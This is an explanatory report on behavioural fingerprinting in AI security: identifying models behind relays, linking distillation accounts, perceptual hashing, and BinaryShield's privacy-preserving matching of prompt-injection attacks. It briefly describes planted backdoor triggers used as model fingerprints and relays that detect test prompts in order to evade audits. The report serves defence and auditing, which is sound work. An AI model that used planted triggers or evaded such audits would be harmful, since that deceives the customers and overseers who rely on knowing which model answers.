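# Fingerprinting in AI security: identifying models, users and campaigns from behaviour

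## What fingerprinting means in AI security

In AI security, fingerprinting means recognising the source of some activity from patterns in its behaviour. The source may be a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text), a person using one, or an operator running many accounts at once. A fingerprint is a set of measured features stable enough to recur and distinctive enough to help tell one source from others. It is a behavioural signature if the features come from what the source does or writes rather than from a name, password or key it presents.

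Developers can use fingerprinting to find unlicensed copies of their models and banned customers who return under new accounts. Customers can use it to check whether a reseller is supplying the model they paid for. Attackers can use it too. Many online services conceal which model they run, and Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) point out in *AdaptPrint* that anyone who identifies the model can target its particular weaknesses.

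### From fingertips to browsers

The Chinese used impressions of the skin's ridges as proof of identity perhaps as early as 300 BC, according to a history in the library of NCJRS, a US criminal justice reference service. The forensic method dates from the late nineteenth century. Henry Faulds connected prints to individuals (Hutchins, 2010, in the *Fingerprint Sourcebook*). Francis Galton wrote the first book on their forensic use, and Edward Henry, a British police chief in Bengal, built a classification system on Galton's research (*Evolution of Fingerprint Technology*, Evidence Technology Magazine, 2003). In 1892 a thumbprint at the scene solved the murder of two children in Buenos Aires, by most accounts the first homicide solved with a fingerprint. Henry's classification system mattered as much as the prints did, because a print from a crime scene is of little use to police who cannot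 find its match among the thousands they hold.

Engineers later borrowed the word for machines. Cameras, typewriters and quartz clocks have small manufacturing variations that show in their output. Browsers vary too, because their owners configure them differently. A website can request a visiting browser's version, time zone, screen size, fonts and plug-ins, and the combination is often rare. *Browser Fingerprinting* (Laperdrix, Bielova and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this technique with cookies, which are identifiers that a site stores on the visitor's machine. A fingerprint leaves nothing there for the visitor to delete.

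The term "browser fingerprinting" is credited to Peter Eckersley's *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (2010). Eckersley collected fingerprints from 470,161 browsers and found that 83.6% were unique in the sample. He measured the information in a fingerprint in bits. If a share *P* of all browsers has a certain fingerprint, observing it yields −log₂ *P* bits, and each bit halves the number of browsers it could have come from. The average in his data was at least 18.1 bits, so at best one in 286,777 other browsers would share the fingerprint of a browser picked at random.

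His visitors were people who cared about privacy, and other samples have produced different figures. *Actions speak louder than words* (2020), a study of how to detect websites that fingerprint, gives a range of 33% to 84% in earlier research, depending on the features and the population. More recently, Berke (2025) found a unique fingerprint for about 60% of 8,400 US users. Uniqueness also depends on the size of the group, since a browser that is unique among 8,400 may match many others among a billion.

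The definition also requires stability, which Eckersley's data supported less well. Of 8,833 visitors who accepted cookies and came back over a period of more than a day, 37.4% had at least one change of fingerprint. But a simple rule for matching a changed fingerprint to its earlier version was right in 99.1% of the cases where it made a guess, with false positives under 1%. For this reason, *Fingerprinting the Fingerprinters* (2020) treats a browser fingerprint as a "statistical" identifier, which can change as long as a tracker can link its successive versions with fair confidence.

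Models and their users gave the method new things to measure. A researcher who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training has set, can compare them directly with another model's. Outsiders usually see only questions and answers. On the other side of the same exchange, the company running the model sees its customers' prompts, their timing and the tools they call. (Content moderators also speak of fingerprints, meaning short codes for known images and videos; perceptual hashing of this kind recognises a file and leaves open who sent it.)

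### Measuring, storing, comparing, deciding

Every fingerprinting method, whether for inked prints or language models, uses the same four steps. An investigator measures some features, stores a reference for each known source, compares new evidence with the references, and applies a threshold to decide whether the resemblance is close enough to count as a match.

The result of fingerprinting depends largely on the choice of features. W3C's *Mitigating Browser Fingerprinting in Web Specifications* (2025), a note by the web standards body's privacy group, separates passive fingerprinting, which uses only what a browser sends anyway, from active fingerprinting, in which the site runs code to find out more. The same distinction applies to models. An investigator can study a model's ordinary output or send it an active probe, a question chosen because the answer helps identify the model. Li and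 colleagues explain that good probes are hard to write because the answers must be similar each time from one model but differ between models. A request for a romantic poem produces very different text each time, even from one model, while a question about the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics gets nearly the same answer from every model. The researchers therefore had another model write questions between these extremes, such as a product comparison with several constraints to reconcile, where the structure of the answer is predictable but the wording and emphasis still vary by model.

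Li and colleagues assembled 27 known models as references and gave each the same neutral instructions. They then put questions to the unknown service and the reference models, scored the similarity of the answers, and picked the reference model with the highest total. This pick was correct in 80.6% of cases, and the correct model was among the top five in 92.1%.

A fingerprinting test can also fail because its reference is wrong, even when the comparison itself is sound. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a model's style shifts with the conversation so far, so a reply late in a long exchange no longer resembles the same model's replies in a fresh one. Tests calibrated on fresh conversations flagged genuine models in long ones at rates of up to 100%. Tian's remedy is to ask the claimed model for new replies to the same conversation and use those as the reference.

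Without a threshold, a method that picks the nearest candidate will name one of the 27 models even when the service runs a different one. To answer "none of these", which researchers call the open-set case, the method needs a minimum degree of resemblance, which somebody has to choose. This threshold is easy to overlook because picking the nearest candidate seems not to need one.

### Identification, verification, linking and attribution

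A match can answer several different questions, and the evidence that suffices for one may fall well short for another.

Identification means working out which of many possible sources produced the evidence. For example, a security team might want to know which of 27 models runs a shop's chatbot. Verification tests a single claim. A customer who pays for Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, and doubts that Sonnet is answering only needs to check whether the replies fit Sonnet. Identification is usually harder because each added candidate is another chance for a wrong one to match the evidence best.

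Linking means judging that two or more accounts or sessions share a source, without naming it. If two accounts use the same oddly worded template and one always stops as the other starts, a provider might reasonably conclude that one operator runs both without knowing who that is. Attribution means naming the model, person or organisation, for instance when a payment record ties those two accounts to a particular firm. W3C makes the same distinction for browsers. A site can correlate someone's visits from the fingerprint alone, but it learns who the visitor is only when it can connect the fingerprint with something like an email address. For people and organisations, attribution nearly always relies on such outside evidence. For models it can be easier, because a laboratory can query a known model and build the reference itself.

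Published work does not distinguish between these terms. Many papers on models use "attribution" for any match by similarity, including what this report calls verification or identification.

### How often a method errs

Two rates describe a test at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of true cases that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. In *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write them as TP/P and FP/N, where TP and FP are the true and false positives, and P and N are all the positive and negative cases. Either rate alone is nearly useless, since a test that flags every case has a perfect detection rate.

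Tian's method ranks the reply under audit among fresh replies from the claimed model. If the claim is true, the audited reply comes from the same source as the others and is equally likely to land at any rank. With 19 fresh replies, for example, it would come last by chance one time in 20. The tester can therefore set the false-positive rate in advance by choosing how extreme a rank must be to count as suspicious. In trials, the false-positive rate was 5.6%, and after four audited replies the method detected 81% of the sessions in which a different model had taken over.

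Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose a tool scores ten pairs of accounts for similarity. In five pairs, one operator runs both accounts, and these pairs score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. In the other five, the accounts are unrelated, and the pairs score 0.70, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

| Flag pairs scoring above | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 60% | 0% |
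| 0.55 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 40% |

At a threshold of 0.55, the tool misses 20% of the true pairs and wrongly flags 20% of the false ones. This 20% is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally frequent, and lower is better. Another common summary, the area under the curve (AUC), doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true pair scores above a randomly chosen false pair. Here the true pair scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes.

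Both summaries are better for comparing methods than for making decisions about customers. A company with millions of honest users cannot use a tool with a false-positive rate anywhere near 20%, and two tools with the same AUC may have very different detection rates when the false-positive rate is one in ten thousand. Liu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the detection rate at a fixed maximum false-positive rate. Even that does not give the probability that a flagged account is guilty, which also depends on the base rate, the share of all accounts that are guilty.

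### Fingerprints and watermarks

A fingerprint is a by-product of how someone built a model or how a person works, unlike a watermark, a signal that somebody adds on purpose so they can find it later. In one well-known watermark design for text, the generator favours a pseudorandom part of the vocabulary at each step, and the detector tests whether words from the favoured parts appear more often than they would in ordinary writing. Liu and colleagues describe a fingerprint match as a judgment of similarity that gives a probability, whereas a watermark check uses a key.

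Planted triggers fall between fingerprinting and watermarking. A developer trains a model to give an odd, fixed response to a secret phrase, then sends the phrase to a suspected copy to see if it responds the same way. Some researchers call this technique "instructional fingerprinting" and others call it "backdoor watermarking". Liu and colleagues consider the first name misleading, because the developer inserted the behaviour deliberately. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, acknowledge that "model fingerprinting" once referred only to methods that don't modify the model, but they follow the newer usage and apply the term to both kinds, calling natural fingerprints "intrinsic" and planted ones "invasive".

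The narrow sense is more useful for security monitoring, because planting a trigger requires access to the model before its release, and a provider cannot plant anything in a new user's habits. The broad sense also makes error rates harder to interpret. A secret phrase that unrelated models almost never answer correctly may produce very few false positives, but that result does not show how reliably a method recognises a model, or a person, from ordinary behaviour.

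### Distillation, relays and an undefined term

Much of the current interest in fingerprinting comes from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. The strong model can also grade the weaker one's attempts or write practice tasks for it. Laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling another developer's model is disputed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) uses "attack" only for covert, industrial-scale extraction without the original developer's authorisation, often through networks of fraudulent accounts. The text of a single request does not show whether the developer has authorised the distillation.

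Relays make the source even harder to identify. A relay is a service that resells access to another company's model and passes requests on to it. The provider sees the relay's accounts but not the people who wrote the prompts. In a joint advisory of September 2026 on distillation by Chinese companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of such services, known as "transfer stations", which customers use to get round geographic restrictions and avoid being traced. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Such a network may therefore combine many people's behaviour in one account and spread one person's behaviour across many accounts.

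The customer of a relay also does not know which model is answering. Tian studied relays that serve the first turns of a conversation with the model the customer chose, then silently switch to a cheaper one. The substitute tends to imitate the style of the conversation so far. When DeepSeek's model took over from Claude Sonnet in this way, a text classifier's detection of the switch fell from 0.97 to 0.72. When the substitute was Haiku, a cheaper model from Sonnet's own maker, detection fell from 0.87 to 0.54.

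Anthropic's February 2026 post on detecting distillation, which announced campaigns that the company blamed on three Chinese laboratories, did much to spread the vocabulary of fingerprinting. Anthropic wrote that it had built "several classifiers and behavioral fingerprinting systems" to find distillation patterns in its traffic, but it did not define the phrase or give any features, thresholds or error rates. The systems might recognise a particular operator who comes back, or they might recognise distillation as a type of activity, whoever is doing it, in which case they would also be classifiers. The wording slightly favours the second reading, and Anthropic listed its tools for spotting coordinated accounts separately. When it named the laboratories, it cited IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and reports from industry partners as evidence.

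Commentators have gone beyond what Anthropic said about fingerprinting. The trade site AI News reported that Anthropic "advises implementing behavioural fingerprinting", but the company had described its own defences and had not given other businesses that advice. Other writers listed what the systems must measure, such as how narrow an account's topics are, how often it reuses a template and whether the timing of its activity matches that of other accounts. These are sensible guesses, and all of them draw on signs of distillation that Anthropic described, but the company has not said that its fingerprinting systems work that way.

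## How fingerprinting differs from content moderation

A content moderator judges whether an item, such as a post, an image or a prompt, breaks a rule. An investigator uses fingerprinting to find out who or what produced the item, or whether several items share a source. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. A banned customer may return under a new name and ask only for a cake recipe, and a request for malware breaks the rules whoever sends it.

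Anthropic gives an example in *Clio* (2024), a paper on its tool for grouping conversations by meaning. The tool found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the company investigated the accounts, concluded that they were engaged in coordinated abuse, and removed them. Another group of accounts used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play, which broke a content rule. Anthropic does not generally remove an account for one such violation, but it removed these because they were coordinated.

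| | Content moderation | Fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | One post, file, prompt or conversation | A model, an account, or a group of accounts or sessions |
| Evidence | What the item contains, read in context | Features that recur across items, such as wording, timing and tool use |
| Output | Allowed or forbidden, often with a category | A similarity score, a link or a name |
| Typical error | Flagging a harmless item that looks like a forbidden one | Blaming a source for activity that merely looks like its own |
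| Usual remedy | Remove the item or refuse the request | Investigate, then act against the accounts or the supplier |

Errors in content moderation are also easier to correct than errors in fingerprinting. Anthropic found that its classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because the personal information in them looked like an attempt to track someone. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Anyone who reads such a conversation can see the mistake. But if a provider wrongly groups an honest customer with 19 fraudulent accounts, rereading the customer's messages may not help, because they already looked innocent. Anthropic acknowledges that a suspicious cluster may include innocent users, and at the time of the paper it took no automatic action based on clusters alone.

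An experiment supports treating fingerprinting and content moderation as separate tasks. In *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) took detectors that score one session at a time for signs of attack and used the scores to guess which sessions belonged to the same campaign. The guesses were close to chance. A method designed to link sessions, which compared tool use and writing style, reached an AUC of 0.82. The detectors' failure makes sense, since attacks by different people can be equally dangerous.

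### A harmless prompt in bulk

Anthropic has published an approximation of a prompt that it saw repeatedly in distillation campaigns. It begins, "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge." The rest is a request for insights drawn from real data, rather than summaries or charts, and supported by complete and transparent reasoning.

A moderator would find nothing objectionable in these instructions. People routinely assign a model a role, and many real analysts could have written the same text. A second copy would mean little, because people share templates. Even ten thousand copies from one account are easy to explain, because a firm that sells a data tool built on Claude may attach the same instructions to every request its customers send.

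Anthropic describes variations on the prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. Suppose that 500 accounts send 50,000 variants between them. Each account sends only 100, which is unremarkable, so a reviewer who checks the accounts one by one finds nothing. The pattern appears when the provider pools the accounts. The firm with a data tool is then no longer a good explanation, since it would have little reason to spread one product over 500 accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 were also spread thinly, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account.

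Pooled evidence can still have an innocent explanation. A popular template might spread among strangers, or a university course might set hundreds of students the same task in the same week. Investigators need other evidence to rule these out. For example, the accounts that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, which strangers using a common template would not do.

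The content of a prompt still matters because it can indicate the sender's purpose, though it does not identify the sender. Written-out reasoning, for example, is valuable for training another model. Anthropic lists prompts that seek such valuable training material among the hallmarks of a distillation attack, along with heavy volume in a few areas and repetitive structure.

### Perceptual hashing

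Moderators used the word "fingerprint" long before language models became common. When Microsoft (2009) announced PhotoDNA, a tool for finding copies of known images of child sexual abuse, it described an image's signature as "like a fingerprint". Such a signature is a perceptual hash, a short code that is similar for images that look alike. Microsoft explains that earlier tools could find only exact copies, and that offenders evaded them by resizing a picture or adding a small mark.

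Microsoft has not disclosed the full PhotoDNA algorithm. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, inferred the likely steps from public information. The software converts the image to greyscale, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square it computes four numbers, from 0 to 255, that describe how brightness rises and falls across and down the square. The result is a list of 144 numbers. Two images match if the distance between their lists is below a threshold the user chooses.

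Steinebach tested the hash on altered copies of 2,000 photographs. With the threshold at 75, it matched about 76% of copies that he had just recompressed, but only 3% of those that had also lost four rows and columns of pixels at the edge. He had to raise the threshold to between 225 and 250 to match copies missing nine rows and columns. A looser threshold also matches more unrelated pictures. *MONET* (2026), a paper on a large image dataset, gives examples from a different hash, which reduces an image to 64 bits that record its coarse layout. Pictures of a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background, ended up in clusters of near-identical hashes.

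Error rates for hash matching vary widely with the threshold. Steinebach cites a claim that PhotoDNA has a false-positive rate below one in a trillion. The claim comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material. Steinebach doubts the figure and suspects that it mixes measurement with mathematical assumptions. Amazon told reporters that it scans its AI training data with a deliberately loose threshold that yields "a high percentage of false positives".

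Even a correct PhotoDNA match cannot identify a person or an object in the image, as Microsoft notes. Ramachandran (2026) points out in *CaseLinker* that the method also misses images not yet in the database and gives no information about who made or shared the known ones. In 2025, for example, Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of hash matches to NCMEC, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon had obtained the data from outside sources and could not say where the files came from. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tip line, called the reports "inactionable" because investigators could not use them to trace the material to its origin.

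Technology companies have also tried to share information about offenders themselves. Meta (2023) explains that a predator removed from one service may move to another. It helped found Lantern, a programme through which companies exchange signals about accounts and behaviour that break their child-safety rules. But of the 983,602 signals in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 96% were web addresses or file hashes, and only 6,941 (0.7%) were pieces of account information.

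### Actors, behaviour and content

Social media companies had to deal with harmless items in harmful campaigns years before AI companies did. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) states that most posts in manipulation campaigns are not provably false and would be acceptable if real supporters shared them. Gleicher was then head of cybersecurity policy at Facebook. In the previous year, the company had removed more than 50 networks for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", its term for groups of accounts and pages that work together to mislead people about who they are and what they are doing.

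Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy now reserves the term for sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators try to evade detection or appear authentic. The company applies the policy regardless of content or ideology. It removes the fake accounts, pages and groups directly involved, but may not remove real people and communities that the operators drew in.

François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, divided online disinformation into the three parts of her title. She observed that the American public mostly wanted to know which users were Russian trolls, while technology companies concentrated on deceptive behaviour and governments on what people should be allowed to post. She argued that each part needs its own expertise: threat intelligence for actors, consumer protection for behaviour, and moderation for content. In these terms, linking accounts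 gives evidence about behaviour, and attribution identifies the actor.

One of her examples shows that the answers can come years apart. On 11 September 2014, a set of Twitter accounts spread news of a toxic chemical accident in Louisiana. Officials soon realised that the accident was a hoax. It became clear only later that the accounts were coordinated, and the platforms and the US government took a few more years to confirm that the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in Saint Petersburg, had run them. The order was different in the Philippines, where Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in March 2019 because their operators coordinated and used fake accounts. Later analysis found hate speech and doctored photographs of politicians among the posts.

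In practice the three parts are not fully separate. Gleicher wrote that Facebook acts on behaviour, "not based on who the actors behind it are or what they say". Yet under the same policy, Facebook imposed the most severe penalties on networks run by foreign actors or on behalf of governments, including removing the people and organisations behind them. The actor's identity therefore helped decide the punishment, though not whether there was a violation.

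A more basic objection is that coordination alone does not show wrongdoing. The Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020) quotes the legal scholar evelyn douek, who argues that coordination and authenticity are "matters of degree" and that judging them involves values. Ordinary political campaigns also organise their supporters to post together, as the researcher Shannon McGregor noted in the Columbia Journalism Review. Facebook's answer was to make the use of fake accounts a further condition for a violation. AI providers need a similar condition. Fifty employees who share a prompt template are coordinated in every measurable sense, and a fingerprint may link them correctly without revealing any wrongdoing. Their use is a violation only if it breaks a separate rule, such as one against evading a ban or reselling access without permission.

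### From a flagged prompt to related ones

A moderation tool can supply the starting point for a search by fingerprint. A large company may run several AI services that privacy rules forbid from showing one another their customers' prompts, so an attack that one service catches may continue unnoticed in the next. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, describe a system that they designed at Microsoft to let such services compare attacks without exchanging the text. They built it for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text tries to make a model disregard its legitimate instructions. The system works in six steps:

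1. A service's own detector flags a suspicious prompt. This is a judgment about content.
2. Software replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders. This also protects customers whose harmless prompts the detector has flagged by mistake.
3. A language model turns the remaining text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The lists in one set of tests had 768 numbers.
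4. The software keeps only the sign of each number, writing 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise. The loss of detail makes the prompt harder to reconstruct.
5. It then flips some of these bits at random. Each bit stays as it is with probability *p* = e^α / (e^α + 1), where the operator chooses α. A lower α gives more privacy and a less useful fingerprint. At α = 2, *p* is about 0.88, so about 92 of the 768 bits flip.
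6. The service sends the result to the other services. They search their own logs for fingerprints that differ from it in no more than a set number of bits, and report back only how many they found.

Two random fingerprints of this length differ in about 384 bits, half the total, so a related prompt can be recognised despite the noise.

Gill and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reword known attacks. They compared BinaryShield with SimHash, an older method that depends more on exact wording. Both were nearly perfect when GPT-4o replaced ten words or fewer. On full paraphrases, BinaryShield detected 95% of the related pairs, and 92% of the pairs it matched were related. SimHash detected 80%, and 75% of its matches were related. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of each method's two percentages, was 0.94 for BinaryShield and 0.77 for SimHash.

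The researchers also hid attacks in a log of 100,000 entries, most of them ordinary conversations with a chatbot. BinaryShield ranked the right entry first in 79.2% of searches and among the top five in 92.9%. Full embeddings without privacy protection raised these figures to 85.3% and 96.5%, but the searches took 38 times as long. With stronger privacy protection, the share of searches that ranked the right entry first in a log of 50,000 entries fell to 44% at α = 1 and to zero at α = 0.1.

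These results leave it unclear how often fingerprinting would produce false matches in everyday use. The paraphrase test had equal numbers of related and unrelated pairs, and its figures imply that about 8% of the unrelated pairs matched. If attacks matched ordinary log entries at that rate, one search of 100,000 entries would return about 8,000 false matches. An analyst who reads only the top few results would avoid most of these. But every attack in the search test had a true counterpart in the log, so the test did not measure how often an analyst would find a convincing match when the log contained no true one. Gill and colleagues also used only English prompts and did not test whether someone could reconstruct a prompt from its fingerprint.

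A match in BinaryShield means that someone sent a similar attack, but it may have been a different person, because attackers copy successful prompts from one another. In this respect the system resembles PhotoDNA, though it compares meaning rather than appearance. Its design lets services attach other data, such as the region and the tools that the model used, which could help show whether the same person sent both attacks. Gill and colleagues tested the system on prompts alone because no public dataset contained such data.

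### When content is itself a feature

Reading content does not distinguish moderation from fingerprinting, because much behavioural evidence is in the text. Park and colleagues measure style partly by counting short runs of characters. These runs reflect an attacker's punctuation and phrasing, but they also reflect topic, since prompts about invoices will share the runs in the word "invoice". The researchers do not assume that their style features are free of topic, and they checked whether surface features alone could reveal the answers in their test data.

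Content features can be even more direct. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* presents a method that uses the websites an account links to as evidence that it belongs to an influence operation. The researchers score each site by dividing its share of all links from known operations by its share of links from ordinary users. A site that receives 2% of the operations' links and 0.1% of ordinary users' links would score 20. They then discard sites that score above a chosen maximum, so that the detector relies on less obvious signs than the favourite websites of past operations.

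Whether a detector is moderating or fingerprinting depends on what it concludes. A detector that reads a prompt and reports a forbidden request for malware is moderating, but if it reports that the prompt's phrasing matches a banned customer's, it is fingerprinting. A detector that reports only "this looks like distillation" is a classifier, even if its maker calls it something else.

A shared topic is usually weak evidence of a common source, because unrelated people take up the same subject at the same time, as students do before an exam. Even identical content can mislead investigators about its source. Facebook found that deceptive campaigns reused real people's posts and that real people unwittingly shared the campaigns' memes, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Relying on topic also risks penalising people for what they discuss, which a content-neutral policy is supposed to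 prevent.

Investigators can check whether suspected accounts match only because they share a topic by comparing them with other accounts on that topic. If two accounts that ask about tax law are no more alike than any two customers with tax questions, the topic explains the match. A rare topic is better evidence, but often only slightly. A topic that appears in one in a thousand accounts provides about ten bits of information by Eckersley's measure, and on a service with ten million accounts, ten thousand would share it.

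## Identifying a model by asking it test questions

Active probes are possible because a model will answer any question, as often as the investigator likes, whereas an investigator trying to recognise a person has to work with whatever that person happens to write.

Customers who buy access through a relay have the most obvious need for such tests, since they cannot see which model answers. The relay may substitute a cheaper model and keep the difference. It may also run a quantised copy, in which the weights are rounded to fewer digits to save memory and computing time. Many of these customers are researchers, who may then publish results under the name of a model they never tested.

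### What relay customers receive

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at CISPA, a German information security research centre, audited relays that resold access to well-known models without documenting where the answers came from. They found 17 such services and 187 research papers that had used them. They tested three of the 17, which they chose for popularity and range of models. All three offered the same eight models, so there were 24 endpoints (addresses that each serve one advertised model) to test.

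The team identified the models with LLMmap, a method that Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese published in 2025. It sends a few carefully written questions and uses a trained classifier to find the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. One relay's GPT-4o-mini answered most like Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. Two relays appeared to answer requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with its ordinary chat model. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched at all three relays.

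The researchers measured LLMmap's error rates on six endpoints they built, three honest and three dishonest. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones in 3% of trials and missed the dishonest ones in 5%. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average, so 11 failures are strong evidence that something was wrong at these relays.

The names of the substitutes are less certain. At two relays, "GPT-5" looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. A model as small as GLM-4-9B is very unlikely to do so well. LLMmap always returns the closest match among its reference models, and the relays may have been running a model outside that set. In two other failures, the match was a larger model from the same family as the one being sold, such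 as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A dishonest relay would have little reason to supply the larger model.

An endpoint can also pass the test but perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three relays, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short.

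### One-word answers

LLMmap's questions are public, so a relay could learn to recognise them. Prompts from TRAP, a 2024 method, are even easier to spot because they include a string of characters optimised to make one particular model give a predetermined answer. A relay that notices a test prompt can send it to the genuine model and keep cheating everyone else. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, July 2026) therefore uses questions that anybody might ask.

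The method exploits a known weakness of language models, which is that they are bad at choosing at random. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model for ten things: a random number up to 100, a random number up to 10, a favourite number, a random letter, word, colour, animal and city, a favourite colour, and a coin flip. Ask for each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which gives 40 combinations, or "cells".
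2. Repeat each cell 30 times (15 for expensive models), with an instruction to answer in one word and with reasoning turned off. The answer is often a single token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step.
3. Remove differences of spelling and punctuation, then count how often each answer occurs. The 40 resulting distributions are the model's fingerprint.
4. Compare two models cell by cell, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and average the results.

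The divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. Let *P* and *Q* be the distributions of two models' answers, and let *M* be the average of the two. Then

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = H(*M*) − ½[H(*P*) + H(*Q*)],

where H is entropy, the unpredictability of an answer in bits: H(*P*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the possible answers. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer.

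Suppose one model answers "heads" to 90% of requests for a coin flip, and another to 50%. Their average is 70% heads. The entropies are 0.469 bits for the first model, 1 bit for the second and 0.881 bits for the average. The divergence is 0.881 − ½(0.469 + 1), or about 0.147 bits.

Bruckner collected fingerprints from 165 models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosting companies. The survey took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44. The median divergence was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers, which differ by chance, and 0.463 between two different models.

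Bruckner first tried to identify each model's family, such as GPT or Llama, by assigning it the family of the model with the most similar fingerprint. This gave the right family for 59.5% of models, compared with 18.4% by chance. One-word answers therefore carry information about a model's origins, but an investigator who relied on them alone would name the wrong family about 40% of the time.

Verification worked better. Bruckner compared half of each model's answers with the other half and with half of every other model's answers. The equal error rate was 7.3% with all 40 cells, 10.6% with eight cells (about 120 requests) and 23.3% with one cell. These rates are low enough for screening but too high to justify an accusation. If five in a hundred endpoints were dishonest, a test with a 7.3% error rate in both directions would flag four or five of them, along with about seven honest ones.

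The test conditions were also favourable, because both halves of a model's answers came from the same period and the same mix of hosts. When the reference came from a different host, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Of 34 pairs of hosts that claimed to serve the same model, ten were further apart than the closest 5% of comparisons between different models. Even GPT-4 from OpenAI and GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure service had a divergence of 0.392. Bruckner does not treat such gaps as proof of fraud, since an update or disclosed quantisation can also produce them. The survey left out models whose reasoning cannot be turned off, including some flagship models, because hidden reasoning may change the distribution of their answers.

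### Better statistics, mixed traffic and tool choices

Three other papers identify models from simple choices. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) asks the model to name everyday things such as a smell or a poet. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a short list of options and tests the answers for a statistical difference. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers the model several tools that would do the same job and records which one it picks.

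| Method | The model chooses | Requests per check | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruckner | A number, colour, city and so on, in four languages | About 120 to 600 | 165 |
| Parikh | One word in answer to an everyday question | 40 to 384 | 94 |
| Miao and colleagues | An option from a short list | 250 | 16 |
| Wang and colleagues | One of several equivalent tools | 1,000 | 45 |

Parikh's method gets more out of each answer than Bruckner's. Most models name the same few smells, but a model that once answers "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, tends to do so again. The method first samples each known model eight times per question. It then scores each model by how likely it was to give the new answers, adding up this quantity over the questions:

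log[(*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*)].

Here *n* is the number of times the model gave that answer before, *N* is the number of earlier samples from that model, and *V* is the number of different answers across all the models, plus one. Suppose one model said "petrichor" six times out of eight, another never said it in eight samples, and *V* is 20. The fractions are 6.1/10 and 0.1/10, so a single "petrichor" favours the first model by 61 to 1. The added 0.1 prevents one unexpected answer from ruling out a model.

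Forty answers were enough to identify the exact model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials, and five answers were enough in 28.1%. With forty answers to a comparable set of questions, choosing the model with the smallest Jensen–Shannon divergence was right only 65% of the time. One answer per question is too few to estimate a distribution, but it is enough to tell which model would probably have given that answer.

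Parikh then checked 96 OpenRouter endpoints that claimed to serve 13 open models, and 92 matched their claims. This is a much better result than the CISPA audit found at relays, probably because the markets differ. Any company may host an open model, whereas those relays were reselling restricted models through undocumented routes. Neither figure is an estimate for the whole industry.

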